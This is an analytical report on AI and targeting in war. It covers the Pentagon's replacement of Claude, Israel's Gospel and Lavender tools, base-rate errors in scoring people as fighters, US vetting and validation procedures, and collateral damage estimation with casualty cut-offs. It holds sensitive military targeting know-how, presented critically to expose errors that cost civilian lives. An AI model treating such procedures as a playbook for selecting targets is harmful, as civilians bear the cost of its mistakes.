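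On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop limits on how the military could use Claude, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to remove it. The department missed that deadline. In September it was preparing to move all classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In mid-October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" without any effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The department confirmed that it had stopped using Claude in a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. But the BBC's sources said that staff were still using Claude the week before that confirmation, and that it was supporting operations against Iran.

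According to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Sankar said the replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and models whose trained parameters are public, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He did not say which models do which tasks in Maven. Claude could return if Anthropic overturns the ban on appeal. For now, a reviewer can't assume that a target record from September 2026 contains no Claude output just because the deadline had passed. Tests of Claude inside Maven also don't carry over to its replacements, because a different model may leave out different things from the same reports.

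### Scoring people, and the base rate

Scoring people is harder than detecting vehicles because a fighter out of uniform may look like anyone else. The model therefore works from behaviour and contacts. In one common technique, positive-unlabelled learning, developers begin by labelling people the military already regards as fighters. Everyone else is left unlabelled, including both civilians and unidentified fighters. The model learns what sets the labelled group apart and gives high scores to other people with the same features. Since the data contain no confirmed civilians, the developers can't directly measure how often the model will flag civilians.

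That rate matters greatly because civilians usually far outnumber fighters. In an invented population of 100,000 people, 2 per cent are fighters. A model finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everybody else. It therefore finds 1,800 of the 2,000 fighters and wrongly flags 1,960 of the 98,000 civilians, so 52 per cent of the 3,760 names on its list are wrong.

Neither error rate looks alarming. The list is mostly wrong because there are 49 civilians for every fighter. The proportion of fighters in the population is called the base rate. If p is the base rate, s the share of fighters that the model finds and f the share of civilians that it wrongly flags, then:

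share of the list that is wrong = f(1 − p) ÷ [sp + f(1 − p)]

With the same model, the result depends heavily on where the military uses it:

| Fighters in the population | Fighters on the list | Civilians on the list | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 450 | 1,990 | 82% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 1,960 | 52% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 17% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 1,600 | 8% |

A test at a military camp could therefore give an excellent result for a model that would do terribly in a city.

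A reader can't interpret "90% accurate" without knowing what it is a percentage of. The model in the 2 per cent case finds 90 per cent of the fighters. It sorts almost 98 per cent of all 100,000 people correctly, because it rightly leaves 96,040 civilians off the list, but a program that flagged nobody would score 98 per cent on the same measure. Only 48 per cent of the names on the model's list are right, and this is the figure an officer needs when deciding whether to trust one of them.

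The error rate also depends on the threshold, the score needed to get on the list. Suppose the staff lower it to get more names, and the model now finds 95 per cent of the fighters but flags 4 per cent of the civilians. The list gains 100 fighters and 1,960 civilians. About 95 per cent of the new names are civilians, and a check of the earlier, shorter list would not have revealed this.

### Gospel

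The best-known claims about such models concern two Israeli tools used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other physical objects as targets. It is an example of data fusion, and its inputs reportedly include communications, surveillance data, open sources and the movements of individuals and groups, according to RUSI, a defence think tank in London.

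+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023 with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, gave the first detailed account. Its sources, seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services who spoke anonymously, said that Gospel automatically recommended attacks on homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad lived. A former intelligence officer said that the emphasis was "on quantity and not on quality", and that a person looked at each target before an attack but didn't need to spend long on it. Another source, from the army's targets division, said that staff worked through a checklist and felt that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced.

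The Israeli military presented the speed as an advantage. In a statement on 2 November 2023, its spokesperson said that Gospel allowed automatic tools to produce targets quickly while improving the intelligence. The spokesperson also quoted a senior official as saying that the resulting strikes did minimal damage to non-combatants.

Even an accurate model would not settle whether a building is a military objective. A former intelligence official told +972 Magazine that every building in Gaza had something of Hamas in it, so anyone who wanted to turn a high-rise into a target could find a way. If that is right, a model could correctly detect links to Hamas in many buildings that are not military objectives. A link to an organisation that also ran the local government doesn't show that a building contributes to military action.

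### Lavender

In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war described Lavender as a program that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. One of the six, a senior officer the magazine calls B., said the number kept changing because it depended on the threshold the army chose. On days without enough targets, he said, the army attacked at a lower threshold.

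The army used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected, and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90 per cent of the time. After that, the sources said, officers could adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why it had chosen a name. B. and other sources said that the only remaining check on a junior suspect's identity was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. estimated that he spent about 20 seconds per target on this check, often just listening for a male voice. An assessment of civilian harm still followed.

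That check could not catch a civilian man whom the system had marked in error. According to the sources, this happened to police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives, whose communication patterns might be similar to a militant's, and to residents who shared a name and nickname with a militant. It also happened to people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant, which B. considered the most common mistake. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. If so, the model was trained on some civilians as examples of militants and would have tended to flag more people like them.

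The staff sampled people whom the machine had already selected, so the 90 per cent is the share of the list they found to be correct. That figure already takes the base rate into account, so the worked example does not imply that half of Lavender's list was wrong. If the rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 would be errors.

There are good reasons to doubt that the 90 per cent accuracy rate held. The staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing, so they may have counted some civilians as correct results. The sample also came from one moment, and a lower threshold would normally add a larger share of wrong names. At 90 per cent accuracy, a list of 37,000 names would include 33,300 correct ones, but Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, according to the magazine's earlier report. Lavender also covered Islamic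 Jihad, which could account for the difference, but only if the system had found nearly every member of both groups. It seems more likely that the list at its peak was less accurate than the sample, or that the definition of a militant had widened.

### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian in April 2024. The IDF said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called the tool "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said the tool was not a list of people whom forces could attack.

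A longer statement by the IDF (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026, describes both tools as aids that direct analysts to relevant information. Gospel suggests physical objects that may have a military connection. The analyst must then independently examine the basis for the suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve any resulting target. Lavender organises existing intelligence on members of armed groups, and a person's presence in it can't be the only reason for treating him as a target. Operational commanders decide on strikes, not the analysts who identify targets.

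Earlier statements from inside the military are hard to reconcile with the denial. In a February 2023 lecture, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". His slides, which +972 Magazine obtained, showed the tool learning the features of known Hamas members and rating other Palestinians by their similarity. He also said people set the threshold and made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. If it was a separate tool, the IDF's description of Lavender as a database could be accurate, but the IDF would still need to explain its broader claim that it has no system that tries to predict who is a terrorist.

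The two accounts of the human check may both be true, since the IDF is mostly describing what its rules require and the officers are describing what they say people did. People may not have had time to examine every target independently, even if they were ordered to.

### The inputs, and what remains unverified

Human Rights Watch objects mainly to what goes into the tools. It argues that positive-unlabelled learning is unsuitable for identifying lawful targets, because an algorithm's criteria for suspicion do not come from the law of war, which presumes people are civilians. The labels could also be biased, because Israeli authorities define terrorism and hostile organisations broadly. In the West Bank, for example, the military has banned Palestinian human rights groups as terrorist organisations.

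Some of the features look especially weak in wartime. A 2021 book by the head of Unit 8200, Yossi Sariel, describes a "target machine" much like Lavender. It suggests that sharing a chat group with a known militant, or frequently changing phones or addresses, could raise a person's score. Sariel doesn't name Lavender, so its actual features may differ. Getting a new phone every few months might be unusual in peacetime, but in a war that has displaced most of the population, people lose their phones, share them and move repeatedly. A model trained on earlier behaviour could then treat the effects of the war as signs of membership.

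Phone data can also mislead forces when they try to locate the person. Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted officers when a marked person's phone entered a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm other technical details. It considers phone location too inaccurate to show that a specific person is in a specific place at a specific time. A force could therefore identify the right person and still attack a house when that person was not there.

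This criticism does not independently confirm the magazine's numbers, since Human Rights Watch relied partly on the same press reports. The organisation also said it could not document when and where the military used the tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. Fortune (2024) noted that the magazine named none of its sources and that Fortune could not verify their account. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the evidence suggests the purpose was speed rather than accuracy. It adds that nobody can fully assess the reported claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, also treats the two accounts as opposed and in need of reconciling.

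The sources also disagree about how long the practice lasted. One officer told +972 Magazine that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save munitions. Another said that officers took several weeks to enter everyone marked by Lavender into the tracking systems. The number of strikes that began with either tool is unknown, as is the number of people who died because of a wrong identification.

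The best-supported claim is that the Israeli military built software to rate people by their resemblance to known militants, because one of its officers described such software in public. The 37,000 names, the 20 seconds and the 10 per cent error rate rest on testimony from anonymous officers to one investigation, although these officers spoke from direct experience and agreed on much of the procedure. The military could test their account against its own records, if those show when an analyst opened each name, which intelligence the analyst read and how many names the analyst rejected.

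## Vetting, validation and target lists

A potential target goes through the same checks whether an analyst or a model first proposed it. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 standards, each command must first review a new target folder independently, and a folder that fails goes back to its developer with detailed feedback. In its student guide, the Joint Targeting School (2017) also recommends an independent technical review, so that mistakes don't spread through the rest of the cycle. If the folder passes, its subject becomes a candidate target and goes through the checks in this table.

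| Check | Who does it | What they see | What they can refuse | What staff record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Intelligence agencies | The folder and their own intelligence | To agree with the description, though they can't block the target | Each agency's vote and comments |
| Validation | The commander or a delegated senior officer, advised by a lawyer | The folder, any votes, the commander's guidance and the rules of engagement | To accept the candidate as a target | The result |
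| No-strike comparison | Staff at each level of command | The proposed targets and the list of protected sites | To pass a protected site | Changes to the lists |
| Restriction | The officer who validates | Concerns about attacking a valid target | To allow unrestricted attack | The limit, its reason, its duration and who may lift it |
| Nomination and ranking | Component staffs, a merging team, a coordination board and the commander | Nominations, objectives and priorities | A place on the prioritised target list | The approved list |

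### Vetting

The command sends its vetting request to four agencies: the Central Intelligence Agency, DIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. It can invite others but doesn't need their votes. The agencies examine nine elements, including the target's name, location, function, sources and importance to its system.

By 2017 the Joint Targeting School was teaching a version of vetting that separated facts about a target from the consequences of attacking it. Agencies voted on seven elements, such as location, function and sourcing. They could comment on four others: the target's significance, the expected effect of a strike, the danger to civilians, and the intelligence the force might gain or lose. An agency could therefore agree that a building was a radio station and still warn that destroying it would end a useful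 source of intercepts.

Each agency votes only within its own field. In the 2016 version, an agency can concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain. An agency that disagrees must give its reasons, and one that abstains must state that it has no relevant expertise or intelligence. If three agencies abstain and one concurs, the summary "no agency objected" is true but omits that only one agency could check anything.

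The Joint Chiefs of Staff also prohibit staff from recording a missing vote as an abstention. Staff must document their attempts to get the vote and tell the commander, or whoever validates the target, that it never arrived. No one may modify the target intelligence during the vetting session, so all the agencies should be voting on the same record.

A routine request covers about 20 targets and allows ten working days. An expedited request allows at most 48 hours, and the command has to justify it, for example by giving the date by which it expects to attack. Citing "operational necessity" alone is not enough.

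### Should vetting be optional?

The 2018 edition of JP 3-60 makes vetting optional. The commander can request it for targets at high risk of being wrongly described and for those that may have both military and civilian uses. The doctrine advises against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies that do the vetting and leave them too little capacity for the riskiest targets. The agencies' answers clarify the risk and uncertainty but do not restrict the commander's authority to attack, and the commander remains responsible for the strike. The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* also calls vetting "an optional process".

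In 2016, the Joint Chiefs of Staff already allowed commanders to skip vetting, but called this "not recommended" and warned that it could significantly increase operational risk. Only the advice about how to use this option changed in 2018.

In 2017 the limit for standard vetting requests was 20 targets per command every ten working days. At that rate, a command with 2,000 candidates would need 1,000 working days, or about four years, to vet them all. The agencies could go faster by spending less time on each folder, but they would probably miss more errors.

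There is also a good reason not to give the agencies a veto. They vote on whether a description is accurate, while the commander has to weigh the whole operation and answer for the result. But a commander who overrules a disagreement about what a building is should be able to point to better evidence, because authority over the operation doesn't make the description correct.

The main weakness of optional vetting is that staff use the existing record to decide which targets are risky. They can easily spot a folder with thin sources, but one that describes a military site in detail and without caveats may look low-risk even if the site closed years ago. Nobody then sends it to the agencies that might know about the closure.

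An invented example shows how much this choice matters. A command has 1,000 candidate records, of which 30 are wrong. It sends the 200 that look riskiest for vetting, and the agencies catch 80 per cent of the wrong records they see. If 25 of the 30 are in that group, they catch 20. If only 10 are, they catch 8. If the agencies instead vetted all 1,000 records less carefully, they would have to catch 67 per cent of the wrong records to match the first result, but only 27 per cent to match the second.

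Selective vetting works well if the staff are good at guessing which records are wrong. A command could test this by also sending a random sample of the records it considers safe for vetting. Limited capacity is a good reason to vet fewer targets, but not to skip every target that seems safe.

### Validation

During validation, the officer in charge, often the head of operations, checks whether the candidate target complies with the commander's guidance and the law. A legal adviser makes a recommendation and may propose restrictions. In a coalition, the staff must also consider allies' concerns.

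The legal answer depends on the facts in the target folder. If the folder describes a working school as a barracks, a lawyer could apply the law correctly and still recommend an unlawful target. The lawyer can ask for newer intelligence, but validation does not automatically supply it. Skipping vetting may therefore remove the only check by people with separate evidence about the site.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish between two kinds of validation. A target can be valid for planning, which allows staff to include it in future plans, or valid for engagement, which comes later, when it joins the prioritised target list. A reviewer who reads that a target "was validated" needs to know which kind, because a validation for planning may be years old and conditions around the site may have changed since.

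If a candidate fails, staff remove it from all target lists for that plan. It may go on the no-strike list, but there is no standard list of rejected candidates. Another unit could therefore nominate the same place again unless its staff look up the earlier result.

### The joint, restricted and no-strike lists

The joint target list contains valid targets with no restrictions on attack. Valid targets with restrictions go on the restricted target list. A restriction may be minor, such as attacking only by day, or it may rule out any attack for political reasons or because of the danger to civilians. The record should state who imposed the restriction and who can lift it. Neither list gives a unit permission to strike.

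The no-strike list works differently because the places on it are not targets. Under the Joint Staff's 2015 instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, since replaced by newer editions, the commander responsible for a region approves that region's list and should appoint a single coordinator to manage it. One DIA division maintains data on schools, religious and cultural sites, water facilities and other protected places, while a separate DIA centre covers medical facilities.

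Staff may add a site to the no-strike list or remove it when its use changes. The reviewer should look for evidence of how people are using the site now, because its name and appearance may have stayed the same.

According to the Joint Targeting School, staff compile the no-strike list separately from the candidate list and check targets against it at each level of command. The check is most useful when the records of the protected site and the target come from different sources. If both rely on the same outdated entry, every level can repeat the check and find no conflict.

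Each command also limits how old the intelligence behind a listed target may be. Under the 2016 standards, a target whose intelligence exceeds the limit comes off the list and should go through vetting and validation again before it returns. Until the intelligence reaches that limit, staff should have the target vetted again only if someone has observed a significant change in its function. The age limit is therefore the main protection against changes that nobody has noticed, and a longer limit provides less protection. An auditor should ask for the limit as well as the date of the last check.

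The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commands to delete superseded target lists from MIDB or store them elsewhere, because the database is not a historical archive. An investigator who wants the list as it stood on the day of a strike may need to ask the command for an offline copy.

### Nomination and ranking

The air, land, maritime and special operations components choose targets from the joint and restricted lists and nominate them for action in a particular period. National agencies and the commander's staff can also nominate targets. A team, usually in the air operations centre, merges the nominations, checks them for duplicates and conflicts, and compares them with the commander's priorities. The coordination board reviews the draft list before the commander or a delegate approves it. Restricted targets also need specific approval.

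The Joint Targeting School describes the ranking as two steps. Staff first order targets by the task each one supports, then rank them individually. Without the second step, a minor storage shed that supports the most important task would outrank a major command post that supports the next most important one.

The draft list usually contains more targets than the force can attack, so staff draw a "cut line" where they expect resources to run out. The line is only a forecast, so targets below it have not been rejected. Units may attack one of them if more aircraft become available, and may never reach a target above the line if something more urgent comes up. The ranking reflects how much the commander wants to act on a target, not how good the evidence is.

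### Where software helps and where it weakens a check

Software is well suited to finding duplicates. Two components might nominate the same bridge under different names, and a program could find the match by comparing coordinates. A person should confirm the match, because merging records by location alone could combine two separate targets into one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, for example, count two naval vessels moored side by side as separate targets if each can function independently.

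Comparing lists is another repetitive job, and a program can redo it whenever either list changes. The program should match locations as well as identification codes, because a school and the military site it replaced could have separate records with different codes. A search by code alone would miss the conflict.

Change-detection software compares images from different dates and marks what looks different. It might find a new wall, a new entrance or a playground, and prompt an analyst to check the record again. It can't establish what a building is for. If civilians move into an old barracks without altering the outside, the software may detect no change.

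Programs can also check for missing fields. The targeting manual quoted in Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* requires at least minimal entries on collateral damage and intelligence gain or loss before vetting. Software can reliably check that these fields are filled in, but not whether the entries are sound.

The check becomes weaker if the software fills in empty fields. Suppose the field for a building's current use is empty, and a language model writes "active military barracks" from an old database entry. A reviewer who saw the empty field would have known that nobody had recently confirmed the building's use. The new text hides that gap and looks like separate evidence for the old entry, even though the model based it on that entry.

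A safer design would leave the field marked "unconfirmed" and put the old entry beside it, with its date. The model could still search for newer reports and link to them. It would also help if the reviewer wrote down what the image shows before reading the model's description. Software that updates folders automatically should save the exact version each agency voted on.

### Three checks, or one check three times

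Suppose that three checks each miss 20 per cent of wrong records. If their mistakes are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.008

That is 0.8 per cent, or fewer than 1 wrong record in 100. If all three reviewers rely on the same faulty source, any error it causes the first to miss will also get past the other two. The calculation becomes 0.20 × 1 × 1, and 20 wrong records in 100 get through. Each check still has the same miss rate, so testing the checks one at a time would not reveal the difference.

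Real checks probably fall in between. In the table below, a shared fault makes all three checks miss a certain number of wrong records together. They miss others independently, at a rate that keeps each check's overall miss rate at 20 per cent.

| Missed together because of a shared fault, per 100 wrong records | Total that pass all three checks, per 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 10.1 |
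| 20 | 20.0 |

If the checks share a blind spot that covers 5 of every 100 wrong records, almost seven times as many errors get through as with fully independent checks. Adding a fourth check with the same blind spot would reduce the errors from 5.4 per 100 wrong records to about 5.1, while a fourth check that used separate evidence and also missed 20 per cent of wrong records would reduce them to about 1.1.

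A reviewer should ask what evidence this check used that the last one did not, and the answer should name a source and its date. The evidence could be a new satellite image or a recent report from someone who knows the site. An analyst's remark in a system that isn't connected to the main database, like the one about the school at Minab, could also count, provided that somebody looked it up.

A second signature on the same folder may still help, because a lawyer can notice a legal problem that an intelligence analyst missed. But if everyone who signed relied on the same 2016 image to judge whether the building is still a barracks, the folder contains only one piece of evidence about its use, however many people approved it.

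## Estimating civilian harm before a strike

Validation establishes that a force may act against a target, but not how. In the third phase, capabilities analysis, staff work out how by comparing the effect the commander wants with the means available.

### Matching an effect to a means

Suppose a commander wants an enemy radio station off the air for three days. The force could bomb the transmitter, jam the signal, disable the station through a computer network or cut its electricity. Any of these might work, but bombing could kill technicians and neighbours, jamming might block emergency services on nearby frequencies, and a power cut might also hit a hospital on the same line. Staff drop the options that nobody has legal authority to use and give the commander the rest.

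The wording of the desired effect can rule out options before anyone compares them. All four options are open if the effect is to keep the station off the air for three days, but little except the bomb remains if it is to destroy the station.

The standard US method for estimating civilian harm, set out in a 2015 Joint Staff instruction, applies to conventional munitions and leaves information-related means, such as cyber operations, to separate guidance. A proposed bombing may therefore come with a casualty estimate while a proposed cyberattack has none, even though the cyberattack may also harm civilians.

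### Five levels of estimate

Collateral damage estimation is the standard procedure for estimating harm to civilians and civilian objects before a strike. It predates the current AI tools by many years. The Joint Staff issued a version in 2009 to replace a 2007 manual, and the 2015 edition has five levels.

At each of the first four levels, the analyst marks out a hazard area around the target and looks for civilians, homes and protected sites inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise the analyst goes to the next level, which uses more detailed information and usually adds restrictions on how the force may attack.

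| Level | Question | Information needed | If the answer is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has someone identified and validated the target, and is anything civilian or protected near it? | Target's outline and function, recent imagery, no-strike list, known human shields, toxic materials | The analysis stops if identification or validation is missing; otherwise it continues |
| 2 | Would guided weapons in general keep the hazard away from civilians? | Distances to nearby people and buildings | Go to Level 3 |
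| 3 | Would a specific option do so? | The planners' proposed option | Go to Level 4 |
| 4 | Would it do so with tighter restrictions, given how the nearby buildings are constructed? | Building types and distances | Go to Level 5 |
| 5 | How many civilian casualties would the strike probably cause? | Size and use of each affected building, and how many people it holds at different times | Refer the strike upwards if the estimate exceeds the cut-off |

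Some targets need a Level 5 estimate regardless of the results at earlier levels. These include dual-use facilities, which serve both military and civilian purposes. Analysts count everyone inside such a facility as a civilian unless intelligence shows otherwise.

Approval normally moves to a higher authority at Level 5, when the estimate exceeds the casualty cut-off value in the rules of engagement. A strike can also require higher approval for other reasons, such as a possible toxic release or effects that might cross a border.

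The word "low" is easy to misread because its meaning changes with the level of the estimate. At the first three levels, the acceptable risk is a less than 10 per cent chance that an unprotected person standing in the open would be seriously wounded. At Level 5, "low" depends on the cut-off. If the cut-off is 30, a strike expected to kill 20 civilians gets a "low" estimate. To interpret a "low" estimate in a strike record, a reader needs to know the level and the cut-off.

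### Where the casualty figure comes from

At Level 5, the analyst multiplies the affected floor area of each building by the expected number of people per 1,000 square feet, then by a factor for their exposure. The analyst adds up the results, includes any known human shields and rounds up to a whole number.

The population density used in the estimate can change who decides whether to strike. Suppose a strike would affect 6,000 square feet of an apartment block, and everyone in that area would be a casualty. At 3 people per 1,000 square feet, the estimate is 18 casualties. If displaced families have moved in and the true density is 7 people per 1,000 square feet, the estimate should be 42. With a cut-off of 30, the local commander would make the decision at an estimate of 18, but a higher authority would make it at 42.

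The standard tables give maximum population densities for ordinary activities in each region. These figures should err on the high side for a normal day, but may be far too low for a building where people are sheltering. Analysts can use recent observations of who comes and goes instead of the table figure. If they have no imagery from the last 90 days, they must tell the commander about the added risk.

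Old population data can distort the result too. Marc Garlasco, who worked on US targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily, a trade publication, in 2021 that staff had used historical census figures. He was also helping a university develop ways to use mobile-phone data to estimate how many people were in an area at a given time. Such a model could detect a crowd that a census table would miss, but it would need a way to count young children and others without phones.

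The Joint Staff warns commanders never to treat the estimate as a precise "casualty count". Analysts must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the measures they rely on to reduce harm. If the record contains only a number, somebody may have left out part of the briefing.

### What the procedure leaves out

The 2015 instruction states the limits of its method. The method doesn't account for passing cars, pedestrians and others whose presence nobody can reasonably predict. It assumes that weapons will work as designed, and it excludes secondary explosions, which happen when a strike sets off munitions or fuel at the site. Troops don't need a formal estimate for direct-fire weapons such as tank guns and many aircraft guns, though the law still applies. The casualty worksheet also doesn't count people who die weeks later because a damaged power line stopped a water plant.

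In urgent cases, aircrew or observers on the ground can make a "field" estimate, usually over the radio. The Joint Staff calls this a degraded form of the procedure and says somebody should document it for later review.

A US airstrike in west Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how much the gaps can matter. The target was two snipers on the second floor of a building in the al-Jadidah neighbourhood. According to the Pentagon's account, reported by Defense Daily, the strike killed the snipers and set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there. More than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video monitoring of the building for two days, and the officer who approved the strike didn't know civilians were inside. The military investigator concluded that the officer would have refused if he had known. The estimate would have needed to account for both the civilians and the explosives,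 and the standard method doesn't model such explosives even when analysts suspect they are there.

### If the building is a school

Every estimate also depends on positive identification, which is reasonable certainty before engagement that the object or person is the intended lawful target. The analyst who estimates harm isn't responsible for making the identification and only has to confirm that somebody has made it, which is a yes or no check. Yet the Joint Staff notes that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

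Take an invented building that the target folder describes as an unoccupied military storehouse. There are no civilians nearby, so the estimate is zero. But suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the building is a school holding 60 people, all of whom the strike would kill. Then:

expected deaths = (0.95 × 0) + (0.05 × 60) = 3

The estimate of zero is correct for the building as the folder describes it. The three expected deaths come entirely from the chance that the folder is wrong, and the worksheet has no place to enter that chance. The method would round a calculated 0.2 casualties in a neighbouring house up to 1, but it leaves out the larger number at the target itself.

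The figure of three deaths is an average. In this example, a strike has a 95 per cent chance of killing nobody and a 5 per cent chance of killing 60 people. If a force attacked 20 such buildings and the errors were independent, the chance of hitting at least one school would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

The same calculation can be used to estimate the value of checking the building again. If a new image cuts the chance of a mistake from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, expected deaths fall from 3 to 0.6. On average, that saves more lives than reducing the estimated deaths in a nearby house from two to zero. A command could roughly estimate the chance of a mistake by vetting a random sample of target records.

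A school in ordinary civilian use is not a lawful target, so it would be wrong to add the three deaths to the estimate and approve the strike because three seemed acceptable. The number is instead a reason to check the identification again.

It makes sense to demand more certainty before striking a possible school than before striking an isolated, empty shed, because a mistake about the school would do much more harm. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, describe a tendency to treat certainty instead as a threshold that a target either meets or doesn't. On that view, if 95 per cent is certain enough, the remaining 5 per cent chance of error is ignored.

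### The casualty cut-off value

The non-combatant casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. Defense Daily traces it to 7 October 2001, the first day of the US campaign in Afghanistan, when a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar. Peter Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell, recalled that a lawyer at US Central Command stopped the strike because the four people around Omar might be civilians. Gersten believed they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and US forces lost him.

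According to Gersten, Central Command held a conference some months later to agree on numerical limits in advance. If the limit was six and four civilians were at risk, the commander could go ahead without another argument with the lawyers. This is one participant's memory, and he dislikes the result. Still, his account suggests the limit began partly as a way to protect commanders' freedom to strike, although people later knew it mainly as a restriction.

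The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and its present name was in use by 2011. The limit varied with the target. Gersten gave 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. The officers who described Israel's Lavender system reported limits that also rose with the target's rank. The US limit for most targets was zero for much of the Obama administration, until the military relaxed its rules at the end of 2016.

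A cut-off of zero could send a decision far up the chain of command. In the *Harvard National Security Journal*, Adams (2017) imagines a bomber that has partly destroyed an Islamic State weapons store in Haditha, Iraq. One wounded fighter is lying beside it. US policy counted him as a non-combatant, so a second strike would need the Secretary of Defense's approval. The crew can't get approval in time and leaves, and other fighters recover the weapons. Adams argues that the law protects a wounded fighter from direct attack but doesn't require the attacker to count him as a non-combatant. This hypothetical case shows that a cut-off depends on who is defined as a civilian or non-combatant as well as on the number.

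A record that a strike "went to higher authority" doesn't show that anyone there examined it. Gersten told Defense Daily that he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a cut-off of 15, and that Austin told him every time to use his own judgement. Gersten may, however, have asked only when his case was strong.

The Pentagon stopped using cut-off values in 2018 and removed them from edition C of the instruction. A spokesman said the department had not found them "effective or useful". Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch disagreed, arguing that a cut-off forces commanders to discuss civilian deaths before a campaign begins. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower values led to better outcomes for civilians. They may have, but leaders who set a low value probably also press for restraint in other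 ways, and the two effects are hard to separate. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a cut-off of zero went well beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

Garlasco said that civilian harm mitigation, a wider programme of training, planning, investigation and learning, had replaced the cut-off. The Pentagon has since cut the staff who work on mitigation. The rules may also have changed again since edition C, because the instruction is now in edition E.

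### Why the cut-off is not the legal test

The cut-off determines who may approve a strike, while proportionality determines whether the strike is lawful.

With a cut-off of 5, for instance, a local commander could approve a strike expected to kill four civilians. If the target is one lightly loaded supply truck, those deaths may well be excessive. A strike expected to kill eight civilians would need higher approval, but it could still be proportionate if it was expected to stop a missile launch against a crowded city.

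Because the legal test also covers injuries and damage, a strike that kills nobody but destroys a town's only clinic still needs a proportionality assessment. The attacker must also take feasible precautions even when the estimate is well below the cut-off. If waiting an hour would save two lives without any military disadvantage, the attacker must wait, even if the cut-off is 5.

### Does counting displace judgement?

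Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, argues that over-reliance on computational models risks pushing aside the judgement that the law requires and making civilian harm seem normal. She traces this reliance back to the Vietnam War, when the US military measured its progress in villages using a data system with subjective and manipulated inputs.

Part of her argument is psychological. People tend to stay close to the first number they see, an effect called anchoring. A commander who sees an estimate of 12 deaths may adjust it only slightly when new information comes in. A cut-off can have a similar effect, because people start to treat a limit on who may approve 10 deaths as permission to cause that many.

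The other part concerns the order of the legal steps. Dorsey says an attacker must first take all feasible precautions, and should assess proportionality only for the harm that remains. A commander who starts with an allowance of 10 deaths may go straight to asking whether 10 is acceptable, without first asking how to reduce the number to two.

Gersten comes close to agreeing with Dorsey that the cut-off was an attempt to turn a commander's judgement into a number, although he wants to give commanders more freedom and she wants to protect civilians. Dorsey's case is still mostly about a risk. She draws on history and on research into how people use automated advice, but doesn't compare commanders who saw a number with those who didn't. In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), she also accepts that AI tools can sometimes help protect civilians.

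The argument for numerical estimates is that they make decisions more consistent and easier to review. The Joint Staff wants every command to use the same method so that commanders have a common basis for deciding. If one officer expected two deaths and another expected 20 from the same strike, a reviewer could compare their inputs to see why. The reviewer would have almost nothing to check if the record said only that the commander considered the harm acceptable. CICDE (2014), the French military's joint doctrine centre, describes its version of the method as support for a decision rather than a restrictive framework. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, argues that militaries need better technology, including AI, to reduce harm, but he also lists flawed thinking, poor procedures and inadequate training among the obstacles.

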